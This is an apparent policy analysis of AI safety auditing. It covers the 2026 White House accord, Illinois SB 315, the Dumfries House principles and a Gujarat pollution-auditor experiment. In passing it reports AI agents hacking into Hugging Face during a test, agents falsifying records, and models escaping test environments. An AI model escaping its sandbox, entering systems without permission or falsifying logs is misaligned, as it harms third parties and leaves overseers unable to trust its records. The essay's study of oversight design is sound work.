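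The SEC's earlier AI cases concerned companies that exaggerated their AI's abilities. Delphia, one of the two investment advisers that settled with the SEC in 2024, had claimed to use its clients' data in its investment algorithms when it did not. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had exaggerated how much of the order-taking at drive-through restaurants its AI could do without human help, but did not fine the company. Investigators could resolve both cases by finding out what the product did. Proving that a company exaggerated a model's safety is harder, because experts may disagree about what the safety tests showed.

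Investor lawsuits are also an imperfect way to protect the public. Under the 1933 law, investors generally recover money only if the shares fall below the price they paid. If an agent harms thousands of people but the share price keeps rising, those people must rely on a different law.

### What the law can teach companies to leave out

Deception law does little about a company that is openly reckless. If a developer truthfully announced that it tested dangerous models without filters, on machines they might escape from, and with nobody watching at night, it would have deceived nobody. A state could still argue that the tests were unfair or a public nuisance, but it would have to weigh their danger against their value, which is much harder than showing that a statement was false.

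Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to be vague. A lawyer who read California's complaint might advise a client to replace "constant oversight" with "appropriate oversight". Anthropic's warning that its safeguards may fail offers similar protection, because it will be harder to claim later that the company promised they would work.

The cases could also discourage developers from warning about risks. California cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. The inference is fair, since a company that knows about a danger has more reason to guard against it. But other developers might publish less research on how their models misbehave in response.

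Market pressure limits how vague companies can be about safety. A hospital or bank that gives an AI agent access to its records will want specific security assurances and can insist on them in a contract. Parents choosing a chatbot have no such bargaining power, and neither did Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test. To protect them, legislators have to specify what companies must disclose. Consumer-protection and securities law can then help punish companies that make false disclosures.

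## The White House accord of 2026 and the hiring of outside auditors

Consumer-protection law can punish a false safety claim only after someone discovers that it is false. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies agreed with President Trump to have outsiders check whether their safety controls worked. In December they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary and does not forbid companies from picking auditors they expect to be lenient. Four economists tested what happens in India when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors, and found a large difference.

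### The four points of the accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four points. Each company agreed to:

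1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls work as intended;
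4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

The third point goes further than the pledges the White House obtained in 2023, which included attacks on models by outside testers but no outside check on a company's controls. An auditor who checked OpenAI's controls before the attack on Hugging Face in July could have discovered that OpenAI's review system wasn't running on the agents. A laboratory that tested only the model might well have missed this.

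The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets companies choose the easier option of hiring an evaluator, who can run some tests and report the results without giving a formal opinion. A company that already pays a laboratory to test its models might argue that it needs to do little more.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, which was already investigating AI developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Duball noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

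### The dates agreed in December

The administration's Super Intelligence Force met with the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) quotes much of the White House's statement, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik gives the passage on technical controls more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Step | Date | The White House's wording |
|---|---|---|
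| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" do this |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | They "agreed to announce" it |
| Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | They "committed to" this |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | They "will aim to" do this |

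The order of these steps is odd, because an auditor who started work on 31 December might have no agreed standards to audit against for another month. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so it could review the company's compliance before the auditor has had time to check much.

The technical controls, which are meant to keep models out of systems they should not enter, have no completion date. By 31 December a company has to announce only how and when it will introduce them. These are the controls that failed in July, and a company could meet every December and January deadline without having them in place.

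Press descriptions of the dates conflict. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a Semafor report that the companies had agreed to binding deadlines, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. LaCasse also lists internal controls as due on 31 January, although the White House's statement mentions only minimum standards for them. The word "binding" is misleading if readers take it to mean that a court or agency could punish a late company under the accord. Even the White House described the board committee's review only as an aim.

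Companies still have reasons to meet the dates. None will want to be the only signatory without an auditor, and all of them saw the administration take Anthropic's models off the market in June. If a company announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could also check whether that was true. By January, outsiders should be able to learn whether each company says it has an auditor, but they may learn nothing about what the auditor is allowed to see.

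### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the Washington meeting, several of the same companies supported a looser pledge in London. King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December he launched ten principles that came out of that meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran the confidential discussions between the September meeting and the launch.

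The principles state that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people must remain in control of it. They also address "potential existential risks", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Under more specific principles reported in Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, and red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement.

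LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but Freedom Bunker writes that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them without formally signing. Freedom Bunker also writes that there is no enforcement or reporting requirement. According to the launch text in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

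An auditor would struggle to check whether a company had been "transparent by design", but could check work such as deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and monitoring the system as it changes. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, listed these among the steps needed to turn the principles into practice. The principles may be more useful to diplomats, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

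### What makes an audit informative

An auditor's favourable opinion is informative only if a careless company would find it harder to get than a careful one. The auditor therefore needs a standard that a careless company would fail. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write. Under the accord, the companies will meet to develop standards and best practices, but the standards due in January are "internal", so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a standard that was far too low.

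The auditor also needs to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend audits that cover a company's products, its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. A first-level audit is limited in time and access. At the fourth level, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditor. The Decoder reports that the first level roughly matches the outside testing companies already allow, while the fourth is supposed to be reliable enough for an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues propose the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The accord's four points don't specify a level, so a company could keep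 its current arrangements and call them an audit.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence an auditor might want into four kinds. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts, and procedural information covers internal reports and the design of controls. Auditors get operational information by interviewing staff and reading incident records, and technical information by examining logs, code and monitoring systems. An auditor visiting OpenAI in early July could have confirmed from structural and procedural information alone that the company had a process for handling alerts. The auditor would have needed incident records or interviews to learn that staff had let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June.

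The same paper compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of a company's governance. Auditing a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence about its capabilities, but the findings go out of date fastest. If a company releases a frontier model every 49 days, the median gap in 2026, it will release about seven between annual audits. Findings about who can switch off the monitoring or overrule the safety team are likely to stay accurate for longer.

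The accord's internal team resembles the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues describe, which is already standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors report directly to the board so that executives cannot suppress their findings. A direct line to the board could have helped the OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went to executives who wanted the tests finished. But the accord makes the internal team responsible for both finding problems and ensuring that the company fixes them. If the team designs the fixes, it will later have to judge its own work. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists.

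Even a well-informed auditor may have a financial reason to give a favourable opinion. Suppose a client pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the work for five years if the opinion is favourable and lose it otherwise. An auditor who honestly reports a bad result then loses $10 million. If one false opinion in ten is discovered, the penalty for a false opinion has to exceed $100 million to make lying unprofitable. If somebody else chose the auditor and paid the same fee whatever the result, the auditor would have much less to gain from lying.

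Finally, someone who can act on the auditor's opinion has to read it. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Directors can dismiss an executive who ignores a warning, but they also have duties to shareholders, who may profit from an early launch. The accord's four points do not require the company to show the opinion to a regulator or the public.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

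Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting industrial plants to undergo outside audits. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict when researchers studied them. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

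But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. This suggested that auditors were not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, so that the groups would be similar apart from the way the audits worked. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

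- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
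- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took backchecks at control plants, which showed that auditors under the ordinary system greatly underreported pollution. For particulate pollution, such as soot and dust, the auditors reported 7% of the control plants' readings as over the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59% over it. The auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%.

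Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in the control group falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about 5% in the treatment group. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, treatment plants were also polluting less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to lose from an honest report.

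The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty, because a few control plants with extremely high readings strongly affected the average. When the researchers capped such readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. They had reasons to believe the high readings were real, including those plants' records of breaking the rules.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that pay mattered. But the bonuses began at all the treatment plants at the same time, so something else might have contributed to the jump.

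### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who wants another contract has the same reason to please the client as auditors in Gujarat had. The trial also suggests that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough, because Gujarat's rules provided for all three when nearly a third of readings were false. A government could copy the central payment fairly easily by charging each AI company a fee and paying the auditors itself.

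Backchecks of AI audits would need a different design. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of being checked by the colleges, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). An AI auditor with one client would face only a 20% chance of being checked if the authorities repeated one audit in five. Checking part of every audit would work better. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's agents never left their test environment, but they did so in 2% of test runs. A second team that read 200 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one case, provided it could recognise one.

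The measurement is the hardest part to copy. Two colleges that sample the same chimney should get similar results, and the law sets a limit on soot, but two AI auditors could read the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient. The records may also be less reliable than a chimney sample, because agents can falsify them, as METR found at OpenAI. Random assignment would also be difficult, because frontier AI has far fewer qualified candidates than the 42 audit firms working in Gujarat in the trial's first year.

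Gujarat also had a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants. An honest report could therefore be very expensive for a plant, which is probably why honest reports led to less pollution. The accord has no such regulator. If an honest auditor told a company's directors that its controls don't work, they could still launch the next model.

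Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A government can't use the pollution trial to estimate how much an AI audit would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but the trial is good evidence that auditors described as independent may not be honest.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. An auditor typically examines a company for a limited period and gives an opinion, while an embedded evaluator stays and may see a problem in time to stop it. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have objected to continuing the hacking test, whereas an annual audit might not have uncovered the alert until months after the attack on Hugging Face.

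Employee-like access doesn't let an evaluator stop a test or tell anyone outside the company about it. Evaluators who stay a long time can also find it harder to be critical. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial when they become deeply involved in their clients' interests. Moving evaluators between companies might help, but the companies would then worry about evaluators taking secrets with them.

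The accord and the December dates don't include embedded evaluators, so a company could comply with both and still delay what it promised in September. It is unclear how many evaluators, if any, had started work at Anthropic or OpenAI by early December. To judge whether the companies have kept the promise, a regulator would need to know who the evaluators are, when they started, what they can see and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission.

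### Illinois's audit law and two Californian bills

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do so. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees the law as a move from asking companies to describe their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work, and compares its audit requirement with the one for online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act.

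The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It applies to the same large developers as California's SB 53.

| Question | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Whether the company substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure duties |
| What can the auditor see? | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
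| Who chooses and pays? | Not specified | The company, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay cannot depend on the result |
| Who gets the report? | A committee of the board | The company; the public and the state get a redacted copy within 30 days |
| What if there is no audit? | No penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| What if the auditor's opinion is false? | No penalty | No penalty on the auditor in the Act |

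SB 315 is much stronger than the accord, particularly on access and publication. The auditor must explain any material departure from the Act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

But Illinois lets the company choose its own auditor. The ban on payment by results stops a company from promising a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, a problem that random assignment addressed in Gujarat. The Act already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering it, so the state could collect audit fees in the same way and appoint the auditors itself.

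The company also partly sets the standard it is audited against. SB 315 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, so the auditor checks whether it did. A vague framework will make the audit easier to pass, just as it makes California's law easier to obey. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted report, from which the company may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but officials may still not see the information that would worry them most.

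The penalties would not deter every company. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a company could save money by skipping its first one and paying the maximum fine of $1 million. But it would then face bad publicity and a fine of up to $3 million the next time, so skipping audits every year would make less sense.

The companies had some influence on the text. According to Rewind 93.5, a local news site, legislators clarified what qualifications auditors need, what the audit covers and how confidential information is protected after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. FMG Law, a law firm, said the audits remained contentious among some industry groups.

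A company could not easily use the White House accord to avoid the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A voluntary accord that doesn't specify the auditor's access or the content of the report is unlikely to qualify.

AB 1405, one of two Californian bills on the market for audits introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. This would address a gap in the Illinois Act, which punishes developers for misleading statements but not auditors who sign false reports. Financial auditors in the United States already face stricter oversight. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2002 law put auditors of public companies under a body that decides who may audit, investigates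 them and sets fines.

SB 813, in its early form, would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a reason to seek it, because they could have used it as a defence if somebody sued over harm a certified model caused. This would also have made lenient certifiers more valuable to developers, who would have been buying protection from lawsuits as well as a good reputation. The attorney general would have had to watch the certifiers closely to prevent a repeat of what happened in Gujarat.

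### Objections to audits

The shortage of auditors is the most immediate problem. Fortune (2026) raised the difficulty of finding enough qualified people. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits, but it was seeking $13 million to support a staff of only 14. The six signatories had less than a month after the December meeting to hire their auditors, and several of the obvious candidates already work with the companies. Irregular, for example, assesses models' hacking skills, but it was involved in the tests that Anthropic's models got out of. If Anthropic hired Irregular as an auditor, the firm might have to judge its own work.

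Much of an audit doesn't require AI experts. Gomez and colleagues point out that people who audit ordinary computer systems can apply their skills to access controls, logging and incident response, and that there are established methods for auditing a company's governance. A security auditor may be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, but can check whether the monitoring was on. Illinois allows auditors to bring in technical specialists, and the 2028 start date gives them time to recruit.

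Critics can also object that nobody has agreed on what a safe AI developer does. This is a serious problem for an auditor judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough, but less so for one checking whether the company told the truth. For instance, an auditor could compare a claim of constant monitoring with the records without settling what ideal monitoring is. Governments could start with audits of factual claims and add standards for safeguards as researchers agree on them. Until then, readers of an audit report would need to understand that a company could pass by honestly following a poor policy.

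The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. An auditor with deep access might learn how to steal a model or defeat its safeguards, and each extra person who knows this adds risk. Trump raised a related worry when he told reporters it was "very hard" for somebody to get into such complex models. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long they have it, or having them work in a secure room. Illinois lets companies require auditors to review material on the premises and take no notes or copies away.

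Those precautions protect the company's secrets, but they could also shield it from criticism. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes, and a second team can't check the first team's work if nobody has kept the evidence. The company could store everything the auditor examined in a sealed archive on its own premises, while the state keeps a digital fingerprint of the files. A second auditor could then check the same material and use the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed it.
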